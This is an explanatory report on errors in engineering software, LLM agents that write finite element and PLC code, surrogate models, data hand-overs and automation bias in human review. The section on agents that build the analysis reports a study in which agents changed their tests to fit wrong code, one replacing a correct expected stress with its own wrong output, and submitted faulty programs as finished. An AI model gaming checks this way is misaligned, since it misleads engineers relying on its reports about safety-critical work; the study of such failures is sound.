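The experts who commented for CROSS noted that a quick check of the stresses in the wall would have shown that no masonry could carry them. They were also disturbed that nobody in the office or on site thought a slab with half its steel looked odd. Building Engineer's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling* describes another faulty wall model. The person who reported it advises designers who are unsure to enter masonry walls only as loads, since that usually errs on the safe side. In Building Engineer's *CROSS UK Report 1301*, a firm describes engineers who take column forces from a finite element model and put them into spreadsheets meant only for evenly loaded slabs.

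The users' mistakes in these cases affected one building at a time, but a mistake inside the software affects everyone who uses the faulty feature. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) describes a building control officer who kept seeing the same calculation error in 2016. A flaw in the design software was causing it.

The latest example is the steel section with erroneous data in a program's database, the subject of CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026). The program looks up a section's area and stiffness whenever a user selects it. Suppose the stored area is 10% too large. A column that should have a safety factor of 1.5 then has 1.36. If 500 firms each use the program on ten projects a year, and one project in twenty includes that section, the error reaches 250 projects a year. A second engineer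 who repeats the calculation in the same program will get the same wrong answer, which is presumably why CROSS stresses *varied* quality assurance. (The 10% is not far-fetched. A user of Autodesk's Robot program claimed an error of about that size for hollow columns in the forum thread *Incorrect cross-sectional area of HSS columns in Robot CSA S16 implementation*, but the claim is unconfirmed.)

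A database error is at least consistent, so once somebody finds it, the vendor can correct it for everyone who installs the update. CROSS's *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (2025) describes a reporter's concern that some engineers still use old versions. An LLM, by contrast, may give a wrong value one day and the right one the next, so there may be no single entry to correct.

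### LLM agents that build and run the analysis

LLM agents, which can run programs, read the results and try again, now write finite element code and build models themselves. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 current models 17 demanding finite element programming tasks, with five attempts at each. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote correct code in 87.1% of attempts without being able to run it. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 82.4%. A year earlier, *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested the older Llama 3.3 on eight simple beam problems and found it too unreliable for engineering use, although it did much better when it was made to write code for a solver.

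An engineer also needs to know whether the tool will get the next run right. *MarkovSim* (2026), a paper on a simulation agent, notes that a "problem solved in one run may fail in the next". Hamdi and colleagues therefore estimated two further figures: the chance that at least one of three attempts is right, and the chance that all three are. These can differ widely. If a model solves a task in three attempts out of five, the first figure is 100% and the second is 10%. The first is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. Claude Opus 5, running its code in a simple agent program, reached 96.5% on the first measure and 77.1% on the second.

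The agents were often poor at telling. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted as finished, and used other LLMs to classify what had gone wrong with the agents' own checks:

- In 73.1% of cases the tests covered too few shapes, loads or outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol tested one solver only on a perfect cube, and it then failed on a distorted mesh. (Wackers lists skewed elements among the features of Sleipner's global analysis.)
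- In 70.3% the agent relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that wrong code can also have.
- In 28.5% the test contained the same mistake as the code.
- In 12.0% the agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code. Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output.

A case can appear under several headings. The percentages cover only failed submissions, so they don't show how often agents check badly in general. In an exploratory trial, Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it without seeing the source, and the chance that three attempts would all be correct rose to 88.8%. This was the highest of any set-up in the study, but it still leaves about a one in nine chance that at least one of the three programs is wrong.

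In other studies, results depend heavily on the length of the task. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents analyzing frame structures solved every problem in all ten trials with the program SAP2000, and 18 of 20 problems in all ten trials with ETABS. Concrete bridge barriers were harder to model. In *Human-Enhanced Loop Modeling (HELM)* (2026), an agent that worked in checked stages completed 40% of the models, or 80% with retries, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5 completed none when building the whole model in one go. Realistic structural models often take hundreds to thousands of steps, according to *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026). If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, an agent has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000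 steps without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

A mistake that stops the program is less dangerous than one that lets it run, because somebody notices when the program stops. A wrong model that runs looks the same on the screen as a correct one. *CAX-Agent* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, FEABench, in which 88% of the commands that LLMs wrote for a simulation program could run, but the LLMs still had difficulty solving the whole problem.

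Hamdi and colleagues specified the formulation, materials and loads in detail, so 87.1% is not the chance that an agent gets a real design calculation right. At Sleipner and in the British house, the programs did roughly what their users had told them to, and the fault was in the model. An agent could score 100% on this benchmark and still enter blockwork as concrete. It might also notice that the blockwork looked wrong, which nobody in the house's design office did, but these scores don't show whether it would.

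### Surrogate models outside their training range

A detailed simulation can take hours, which makes it hard to compare thousands of designs. Engineers can use a surrogate model as a faster substitute. They run the slow simulation perhaps a few thousand times with different inputs, train a model to reproduce the results, and then use that model to predict the stress or temperature in new designs almost instantly.

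A good surrogate is very accurate between its training examples but has little information about what lies beyond them. For example, the standard bending formula makes the stress in a plate under a fixed load proportional to one over the thickness squared. In an invented case, the stress is 25 megapascals (MPa) at a thickness of 20 mm and 100 MPa at 10 mm. A surrogate trained on plates from 10 to 20 mm thick could learn this curve almost perfectly. But if it continued the slope it learned at 10 mm, which is 20 MPa per millimetre, it would predict 200 MPa for a 5 mm plate, dangerously below the true stress of 400 MPa.

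Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on industrial simulations in *SIMSHIFT*. They trained surrogates on one range of inputs and tested them on another. The training included domain adaptation, which shows a model descriptions of the new cases without the answers. The errors below are normalised averages over all predicted quantities, and zero is perfect.

| Simulation | Surrogate | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
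|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling of steel | GraphSAGE | 0.020 | 0.199 |
| Hot rolling of steel | Transolver | 0.023 | 0.679 |
| Sheet metal forming | Transolver | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| Electric motor rotor | Transolver | 0.044 | 0.043 |

For hot rolling, the error outside the range grew tenfold in the better model and about thirtyfold in the other. Inside the range the two were nearly equal, so the usual test on familiar cases would have given an engineer no reason to prefer one. Similarly, in *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026), a model that was not the best inside the range became the most accurate far outside it. The rotor surrogate lost no accuracy, so leaving the range isn't always harmful. The effect depends on how much the physics changes there, which is hard to know without running the slow simulation.

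A model's average error can also fall while its error in the quantity engineers need rises. In sheet metal forming, adaptation cut Transolver's average error outside the range from 0.072 to 0.055. Engineers in practice use the stress through the middle of the sheet, and the error in that value rose from 0.032 to 0.132.

Surrogates also give mixed results on new shapes. Kunz and Choudhary (2026), in *Mesh Graph Neural Network Framework for Accelerating Finite Element Simulation*, trained a surrogate on 11 plates with holes and tested it on 7 others. At best, it reached an R² above 0.97 on an unfamiliar shape under an unfamiliar load, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Older machine-learning methods scored between 0.01 and 0.86 on the same data. In *A Hybrid GNN-FEM Framework for Phase-Field Fracture Simulation* (2026), the purely data-driven surrogate became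 unreliable when a circular hole was added near a crack. A hybrid that kept part of the finite element calculation closely matched the full simulation, including the peak load.

Engineers can easily stay inside the training range when a model has two or three inputs, but with twenty, a design can be within the limits on every input and still be unlike anything in the training data. For example, it may combine the thinnest wall with the largest hole. *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders* (2025) found that errors rose where training data were missing, and notes that the literature often overlooks such tests.

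### Why optimisation selects for error

Engineers want fast surrogates largely for optimisation, searching many designs for the lightest or least stressed. At Sleipner, thick walls would have stopped the base from floating properly, and the designers specified outer walls of 490 mm instead of 500. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a side effect of searching many options, in the context of business decisions. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the option that comes out best is too favourable on average, because an option is more likely to come out best when its error makes it look better than it is.

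Suppose that 1,000 designs are equally good and all have the same true stress S. The surrogate predicts a stress of

S × (1 + 0.05z)

for each, where z is a separate random draw from the standard normal distribution. Each prediction is therefore typically off by 5%, and is as likely to be too high as too low. The engineer picks the design with the lowest predicted stress. Among 1,000 draws of z the lowest is on average −3.24, so the winner's predicted stress is about

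S × (1 − 0.05 × 3.24) = 0.84 × S

which is an underestimate of 16%. If the engineer then makes the part 1.5 times as strong as the prediction requires, its strength is 1.5 × 0.84 × S, and the real safety factor is about 1.26. The loss grows with the number of designs:

| Designs compared | Average lowest z | Underestimate | Real safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.50 |
| 3 | −0.85 | 4% | 1.44 |
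| 10 | −1.54 | 8% | 1.38 |
| 100 | −2.51 | 13% | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | 16% | 1.26 |

The row for three designs matches Smith and Winkler's example, in which the option that looks best of three equal ones falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. A faster surrogate lets the engineer compare more designs, so a lower row of the table applies and the expected shortfall is larger, even if the surrogate is no less accurate than the slower one.

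The result is worse when some of the designs lie outside the training range. If 990 designs have errors of 5% and ten unfamiliar ones have errors of 20%, the lowest stress prediction among the ten is on average 31% (1.54 × 20%) below the true value, compared with 16% for the lowest among the 990. About nine times out of ten, the design with the lowest predicted stress is one of the unfamiliar ones, and a nominal safety factor of 1.5 leaves it with hardly any margin.

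Real designs are not equally good, which helps. Suppose that the average stress is 100 MPa, the true stresses typically vary by 5 MPa around it, and so do the errors. The lowest prediction among 1,000 is then about 77 MPa, and the true stress of that design is on average about 88.5. Half of its apparent advantage is real, so the search was worth doing, but the safety factor is 1.31. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods that correct for this by pulling each estimate towards what one would expect beforehand. Here that means halving the apparent advantage, which gives the right 88.5 on average. (Smith and Winkler had some trouble with simulation themselves. Their correction of 2007 replaces several results in the original paper because of an error in the simulation model, though the disappointment still shrinks as the true values move apart.)

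Correlated errors also reduce the effect. If a surrogate is wrong about one design, it will probably be wrong in the same direction about a similar one, and an error that all designs share cannot help any of them win. With a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two designs, the underestimate for 1,000 equal designs becomes

0.05 × √(1 − ρ) × 3.24

At ρ = 0.75 this is 8%, and the safety factor is 1.38. At ρ = 1 selection adds nothing, but every design carries the same error. If that error is 5% in the dangerous direction, comparing the designs with each other will not reveal it.

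The most direct remedy is to run the full simulation on the winning design before anyone builds it. Because the design was chosen using only the surrogate, the full simulation removes the 16% underestimate if the two models' errors are unrelated, and the engineer can then add material. If the engineer runs the full simulation on ten finalists and again picks the best, a smaller underestimate returns, about 3% when the full simulation has errors of 2%.

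A final simulation cannot catch an error that a surrogate model learned from the same simulation. If Norwegian Contractors had trained a surrogate on its global analysis, the surrogate would have learned shear forces at 53% of their correct value, and a final run of that analysis would have given the same wrong values.

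## Mistakes in generated control code and in data passed between tools

The limits from the design calculations, such as the 12 bar at which the pump has to stop, go into a control program. In factories and process plants, that program usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that repeats a cycle called a scan many times a second. In each scan, it reads the sensors, runs the program once and sets the valves and motors. Cars and medical devices mostly use microcontrollers, whose programs are called firmware. Faults in human-written control software have killed people before, most notoriously in the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s.

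An LLM agent drafts a control program from a requirement in ordinary language and a list of inputs and outputs. A compiler translates the draft for the controller and rejects code that breaks the programming language's rules. The agent can then test the program in a simulator by comparing its outputs with the expected ones. If a test fails, the agent edits the code and repeats these steps. Some systems add formal verification, in which a program called a model checker tries to prove that a stated property holds for every possible sequence of inputs.

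The tests and the properties both come from the requirement, so a gap in the requirement goes straight through them.

### A tank that refills itself

Take an invented requirement for a tank of caustic cleaning liquid: "Start filling when the level falls to 20%. Stop at 90%. Keep the inlet valve closed while the stop button is down." In Structured Text, a common language for PLCs, an LLM might write:

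```
IF Level >= 90 THEN
  Filling := FALSE;
ELSIF Level <= 20 THEN
  Filling := TRUE;
END_IF;
Valve := Filling AND NOT StopDown;
```

This program compiles and passes four tests that cover the requirement: the valve opens at 20%, is still open at 50% on the way up, closes at 90%, and closes when someone pushes the stop button. A model checker could also prove that the valve is never open while the button is down.

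Now a fitter sees the inlet hose leaking when the tank is half full. He pushes the stop button and unscrews the hose. A passing colleague finds the button down and releases it.

| Moment | Level | Stop button | Filling | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level has fallen to 20% | 20% | Up | TRUE | Open |
| Fitter sees the leak | 50% | Up | TRUE | Open |
| Fitter pushes the button | 50% | Down | TRUE | Closed |
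| Colleague releases it | 50% | Up | TRUE | Open |

The valve opens and sprays liquid over the fitter. The requirement covers only the time while the button is down. If it had included "After a stop, keep the valve closed until an operator presses reset", anyone could have written a test that exposes the fault. Machinery standards commonly require such a reset, so an experienced engineer would probably add it unasked, and a good LLM might too.

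Benchmarks can hardly measure mistakes that come from an incomplete requirement, because they need a requirement complete enough to grade against. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) grades firmware with hidden tests, but allows a hidden test only if the written task mentions the behaviour. This is fair to the models, but it means the scores don't show whether a model would handle a behaviour that the task left out, such as what should happen when a button is released. Where a benchmark compares programs with a reference that lacks a needed reset, an LLM that added one would lose the point. The paper's five tasks start with filling and draining a tank and include interlocks and outdated sensor readings. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate of the seven models over 420 runs, though it did not solve everything.

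### How much generated control code works

Several studies from 2026 ran the generated programs as well as compiling them. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 301 PLC tasks, ran each program alongside a hidden reference program with the same inputs, and compared every output after every scan. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 598 firmware tasks on simulated microcontrollers with simulated sensors, buttons and circuits. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, tested seven models inside its own PLC programming agent, first on small separate functions and then on sections of existing plant projects.

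| Tasks | Compiled | Worked | What counted as working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 PLC tasks, one attempt | 84.9% | 74.6% | Same outputs as the reference after every scan |
| 598 firmware tasks, compiler feedback only | 99.7% | About 80% | Correct hardware states in hidden, timed tests |
| 117 PLC functions, SemaPLC agent | 99.2% | 72.6% | Model checker confirmed at least 80% of the properties |
| 65 plant sections, SemaPLC agent | 89.4% | 52.2 out of 100 | Average agreement with the reference's outputs |

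The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other, but in all of them a good share of the programs that compiled did the wrong thing. A better model does not necessarily have a smaller gap between the share of its programs that compile and the share that work. In the first row, 96.7% of GPT-5.5's programs compiled and 84.4% worked. That was the highest working share of the eight models, but the gap of 12.3 points was also the widest. The test did not include the newest models, which did well on finite element code.

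Chen and colleagues found that 87% of generated programs worked when the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, but 49% worked when it had more than 80. Real plant programs can run to thousands of lines, though engineers build them from smaller blocks.

Many of the programs gave wrong outputs only briefly. In one, a light came on one scan after the motion sensor instead of in the same scan, because the program called its timer before reading the sensor. That delay hardly matters for a light, but it may matter for a press that has to stop before a hand gets in. Of 157 programs that compiled, ran and gave wrong outputs, 98 had returned to the right outputs by the last scan, so a test that checked only the end state would have passed them. Checking every fifth scan would have missed 34 programs.

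Faulty firmware can also pass a test if the inputs never change. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a program had to switch a sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light, but a wrong control bit left it stuck on ordinary light. The log repeatedly showed an ultraviolet reading of zero, as expected indoors, so the agent assumed the program was correct. It found the mistake only when it could set the simulated ultraviolet light to 1,500 and still got zero. The simpler checks used in earlier benchmarks, compiling the program or reading its own log, accepted 25 to 39% of broken firmware. When agents could change the inputs and observe the hardware, 89.1% of their programs worked. The simulator's results matched those from real boards on 98.3% of a sample, so these figures are probably not an artefact of simulation.

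Formal verification is more thorough than testing because a proof covers every input and a test covers only a few. For the 72.6% pass rate in the table, a program passed if the model checker confirmed at least 80% of its properties. The benchmark has 607 properties for 117 tasks, or about five each, so a typical program could break one and still pass. But the scoring was too harsh in one respect, because it counted a property as broken if the checker could not decide it.

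The checker had the most trouble with programs that use timers. In a separate pool of 1,293 programs, 32 used the standard on-delay timer, and the checker reached no verdict on any of their 174 properties. For the tank, such a property would be "close the valve if the level has not risen after 60 seconds". Before the test started, engineers also found defects in the checks for 43 of the 117 tasks, which came from an earlier benchmark. Tu and colleagues corrected problems including wrong constants, contradictions and tautologies. A tautology is always true, so even a program that leaves the valve open would satisfy it.

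The plant sections show how control code can fail when several conditions hold at once. One task, from a coking refinery, requires a setpoint of 500 when the flow is low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter is faulty, with the fault taking priority. A draft from the SemaPLC agent compiled but used a single value for both cases. The agent simulated a low flow, got 2,500 instead of the expected 500, and repaired the code. A program from a competing system set the right value for the fault, but a later line overwrote it if the flow was also low. That program would have passed separate tests for low flow and a faulty transmitter. The 52.2 also excludes alarm and fault outputs, which the study recorded but did not score. These are among the outputs people rely on most in a plant.

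The argument for generated code is that it saves time. Tu and colleagues report that agents cut PLC development time by 45% on average in their companies' projects, and they quote an engineer who expected to work overtime on an urgent order but finished the code in a day. These are a company's figures about its own product. They are believable, but an engineer might have spent some of the saved time considering what happens when the button is released.

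### When one model writes both the code and the tests

Extra tests may miss errors in generated code if the same LLM wrote both, because a misread requirement can lead to the same mistake in the code and the test. In the failed finite element programs described in the previous section, more than a quarter of the agents' tests had the same mistake as the code.

Chen and colleagues tried to limit this. Their system had the model write the tests first, in a separate session, and then write five programs without seeing them. It repaired programs that didn't compile and picked the one that did best on the tests. Compared with taking the first program that compiled, this corrected 49 of 2,408 results but made 10 correct ones wrong, a small net gain of 1.6 percentage points.

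The reason is that the model-written tests were unreliable. In a trial on 24 tasks, the researchers ran 138 of the test suites on the reference programs, which are correct by definition. The expected outputs were right for 84% of the scans, but a single wrong one makes a suite reject the program, so only 54% of the suites accepted the correct program. The researchers then planted small bugs in the reference programs, such as "greater than" for "greater than or equal to". Suites that had accepted the correct program caught the bug 73% of the time, with a wide uncertainty range (51 to 91%).

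So "all tests passed" may mean that the program is right, or that the program and its tests are wrong in the same way, and the test report doesn't show which. A different model would probably share fewer of the misreadings, but it would still work from the same requirement. If the requirement leaves out a reset, adding more models won't produce a test for it.

### What gets lost between tools

A control program takes numbers from other tools, usually without all the information their authors had about them. The surrogate model in the previous section was reliable for plates 10 to 20 mm thick. If it passes on only "200 MPa" for a 5 mm plate, the next program cannot detect that the plate was outside that range. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 largely because it reused Ariane 4 software at speeds outside the range engineers had written it for. Inconsistent sign conventions cause similar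 trouble. If one program treats downward forces as negative and the next treats them as positive, the second will interpret a 50 kN downward load on a roof as a 50 kN upward force.

The best-known case is the uncrewed Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in September 1999 after a units error. The software was conventional, so the case is evidence about hand-overs but not about how often AI tools get units wrong. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) gives the details.

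The spacecraft kept its orientation with flywheels. Sunlight on its lopsided solar array kept adding momentum to them, and thrusters had to fire regularly to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A program on the ground calculated the size of the push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used to work out where the spacecraft was going. The specification for the file required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a push of 10 pound-seconds is 44.5 newton-seconds, but the navigation software read it as 10 newton-seconds.

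Unlike the tank requirement, this one was complete, but the programmers did not follow it. Apparently nobody ran an end-to-end test of the ground software that would have revealed the mistake.

There were several warnings:

- For the first four months of the flight the navigators could not use the files at all, because of format errors and wrong specifications for the orientation data. These mistakes got fixed because they stopped the work. The unit error let it continue.
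- Within a week of the first usable files, in April 1999, it was apparent that they understated the effect of the firings. The navigators could measure speed only along the line between the Earth and the spacecraft, and most of the push was at right angles to it, so they could not see how large the error was.
- The spacecraft calculated the same pushes on board, in the correct units, and sent them to Earth. The navigators did not know this until long after launch.
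- The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had dropped a daily half-turn that would have evened out the sunlight, and had not told them.
- When the data conflicted, the team discussed it by email and did not use the formal system for reporting anomalies.

The last planned course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. Over the following week the estimate dropped to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The team discussed an emergency correction, but nobody had prepared one. On 23 September the spacecraft passed behind the planet and never reappeared. With the units corrected, the estimate was 57 km, and the lowest survivable altitude was thought to be 80 km.

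Even the navigators' last estimate was above 80 km, so they were not ignoring a predicted crash. JPL was running three Mars missions at the time, and a team lead and one navigator handled this one. Still, the discrepancy had been there for five months, and engineers found the factor of 4.45 within six days of the loss, once the navigators and spacecraft engineers had discussed it together. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* quotes the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, who called it a "simple error".

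An LLM given both the specification and the ground program might well have spotted the mismatch, but one given only the file would have had just a column of plausible numbers to work from.

A transfer between tools can also lose whole objects. In a 2017 case from the reporting scheme CROSS, summarised by ICE, the designers of an eight-storey building had a building information model, a 3D database from which software generates the drawings. Several columns were missing from the drawings, and the error reached construction unnoticed. The summary doesn't give the cause. Generated drawings look equally finished with or without a column, and a person checking them mostly looks at what is there. Checking the number of columns against the structural calculation would have revealed the omission.

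In *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3*, Dantas (2026) collected 50 PLC programs in 83 variants to compare tools for verifying controllers. One tool could read only a single file format, and the tools interpreted a standard timer differently. A proof about the tank's 60-second limit may therefore hold in the tool that produced it but fail on the controller.

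### Chains of AI agents

Some systems now pass work from one AI agent to the next. For the tank, one agent might turn the piping diagram into a requirement, a second might write the code, a third the tests, and a fourth a summary for the safety case. Each treats the previous agent's output as correct.

A simple model shows what this can do. Suppose that a chain has n stages, that each stage adds a fault with probability p, and that every later stage catches a given fault with probability c. The expected number of faults in the finished work is then

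p × (1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + … + (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹)

With five stages, p = 5% and c = 50%, this gives about 10 faults in 100 jobs. If the later stages catch nothing because they receive a number with no source, it gives 25. Even with perfect checking, 5 faults remain, since nobody checks the last stage. These values are invented, and in practice c will differ a lot between faults, since a later agent will almost always catch a missing bracket but hardly ever a missing reset.

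Measurements on real systems fit this fairly well. Chen and colleagues rebuilt LLM4PLC, a system that plans, writes code and repairs it using the compiler's messages. Compared with a single request to the same models, the extra stages raised the share of programs that compiled from 84.9% to 90.5% by fixing errors the compiler could detect, but the share that worked barely changed, from 74.6% to 74.4%. A rebuilt version of another multi-stage system, Agents4PLC, gained 1.7 points, which could be chance. Both rebuilt versions lacked the originals' formal verification, so these results may understate how well the originals perform.

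AI tools can also reject or break correct code because of faulty tests or misleading data. In 69 cases, one of the five programs was correct but the test-writing system described above did not choose it. In 28 of those cases, the model's own tests had scored a wrong program higher. When the firmware agents of Zhao and colleagues could read the program's log but not change any inputs, they repaired 7.1% of the tasks and broke 6.1% that had worked before, because the unchanging log misled them.

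Other stages clearly help. Tu and colleagues added checks one at a time to an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the plant sections. The score for correct outputs was 23.1 without checks. It rose to 30.3 when the agent reviewed its code against the requirement, to 43.7 with the compiler and to 54.1 when the agent could run the program. The two largest gains came from the compiler and from running the program, which both gave the agent information from outside the model. Tu and colleagues tested only one model here and added the checks in only one order. All these experiments score the finished program, so they do not show at which stage a mistake began or how many agents passed it on.

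Such a chain usually ends in a tidy document in which every sentence looks equally certain. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (Ji, 2026) gives an example from a published specification for engineering models, in which a car must stop from 100 km/h within 10 m on a poor road. When Ji asked Claude where the 10 m came from, Claude answered that the engineering model gave no source, and pointed out that such a stop needs a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tyres can achieve on any surface.

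That was a good catch, but it depended on the number being absurd. A stopping distance of 60 m needs about 0.7 g, which a dry road allows and an icy one does not, and it would probably have looked fine. Ji's point is that the model presents a value in the same way whether it is a verified figure or a placeholder. The value could have come out of a calculation or a standard, or an LLM could have filled it in because the field was empty. A human reader can ask the colleague who wrote it, while the next agent in the chain just uses it. (Ji's paper is a position paper built on three questions to one LLM, so it has no error rates.)

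Ji wants every such value to carry its source and its status, such as "design target, not a verified figure". This would help if the label is true, but an LLM that guessed a number can also guess its source. A label is more reliable when it comes from a record of what the tools did. The SemaPLC agent labels its test results this way. Its control program compares each claim that a check has passed with the log of commands that ran, marks the claim as unchecked if the log doesn't support it, and cancels all earlier results as soon as anyone edits the code.

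## Why human reviewers miss mistakes in AI output

An engineer usually has to read and sign a document after AI tools have worked on it. How many of the tools' mistakes remain depends a good deal on how well people check machine-produced work. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, mostly with students, pilots and doctors. Some experiments now involve programmers, but hardly any involve engineers who review safety documents.

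Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on what a machine's output includes or leaves out instead of checking for oneself. Suppose an LLM writes that a pump stops in 3 seconds, and the reviewer accepts this although the right data sheet gives 10. Psychologists call this an error of commission. If the draft never mentions a closed valve and the reviewer doesn't think of it either, that is an error of omission. The two need separate treatment because a measure that reduces one may not reduce the other.

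### The flight simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, tracking a target with a joystick and pressing buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and named the button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

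The aid announced 88 of the 100 events correctly, stayed silent on 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the events on which it was silent (2.44 of 6), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted them.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid announced properly, but about 2 fewer on the events it missed and 4 fewer on those it got wrong. At these rates, an aid that was wrong on more than about a fifth of events would have reduced the number of correct responses overall, though people would presumably trust such an aid less. The total also counts every event equally, whereas in a hazard log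 the one entry that the tool missed may matter more than the eleven it helped with.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested some obvious remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some had instructions that they must verify whatever the aid announced, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every announcement. None of this made a significant difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias did reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. A firm that adds a second signature and a line saying "check all AI output" is relying on much the same measures. (The second student also had multiplication problems to do, so the pairs resemble a reviewer with a busy colleague more than two dedicated reviewers.)

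Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots had just been told that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all shut the engine down based on the message alone, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough reason to do so. Similarly, the engineers who said in the Omni Calculator survey that they verify AI results may sincerely believe this but not always do it.

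Siddique cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) that traced automation bias to how people divide their attention rather than to mere carelessness. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause and leads firms to favour training, which doesn't address all the causes.

A reviewer can reasonably pay less attention to pages that a tool has not flagged. Suppose that 10 of a report's 100 pages contain a fault, and that a tool flags 9 of them and raises no false alarms. Only 1 of the 91 unflagged pages is faulty, so a reviewer with one day will sensibly spend most of it on the flagged pages. But the tool's 90% detection rate is an average over all kinds of fault. If these ten faults are unusual and the tool catches only 2 of them, 8 of the 98 unflagged pages are faulty, and the reviewer cannot tell the two situations apart.

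### Programmers who start from an AI review

Anchoring, a separate effect, shifts people's answers towards the first one they see, even when they have good reason to move away from it. An engineer who would have guessed that a pump needs 10 seconds to stop might settle on 6 after reading "3 seconds" in an AI-generated draft. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described the effect in 1974.

A draft can also steer where reviewers look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers complete 72 reviews of small programs with planted defects. The developers started some reviews from nothing, some from a review written by ChatGPT, and the rest from a list of every planted defect, which the researchers presented as machine-generated.

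The developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT had raised. They concentrated on the parts of the code it had pointed to, whereas unaided developers commented on widely varying places. (Sleipner's engineers had a similar problem, since software chose where they checked by hand.) Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found more low-severity issues than unaided developers but no more high-severity ones. They saved no time, even with the complete list of issues, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

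This is probably the closest available evidence on engineering review, but the model was GPT-4, the programs were at most about 500 lines long, and nobody's safety depended on them. The experiment also did not find that the AI review made developers miss more of the serious defects, though 72 reviews may have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

People may look at something for longer if they believe a machine wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they looked at code. People had written all of it, but each passage was labelled as LLM-written for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length with or without the label, and the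 researchers take this to mean that they read labelled passages no more thoroughly. The study did not count how many of the planted faults participants found, so it does not show whether the extra time helped. It may have helped, because an earlier study that the paper cites found that people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs.

### Doctors and wrong advice

The largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from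 82% to 46%.

The effects were smaller in another randomised study, of clinicians from 13 American states. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports that accurate AI advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3. When explanations accompanied the biased advice, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that may explain this, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reviewer can compare a safeguard with a drawing in a minute, but checking an LLM's reasons for a controllability score takes nearly as much thought as assigning the score.

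People also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to an LLM scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so the physicians with access to it mostly didn't use its better answers.

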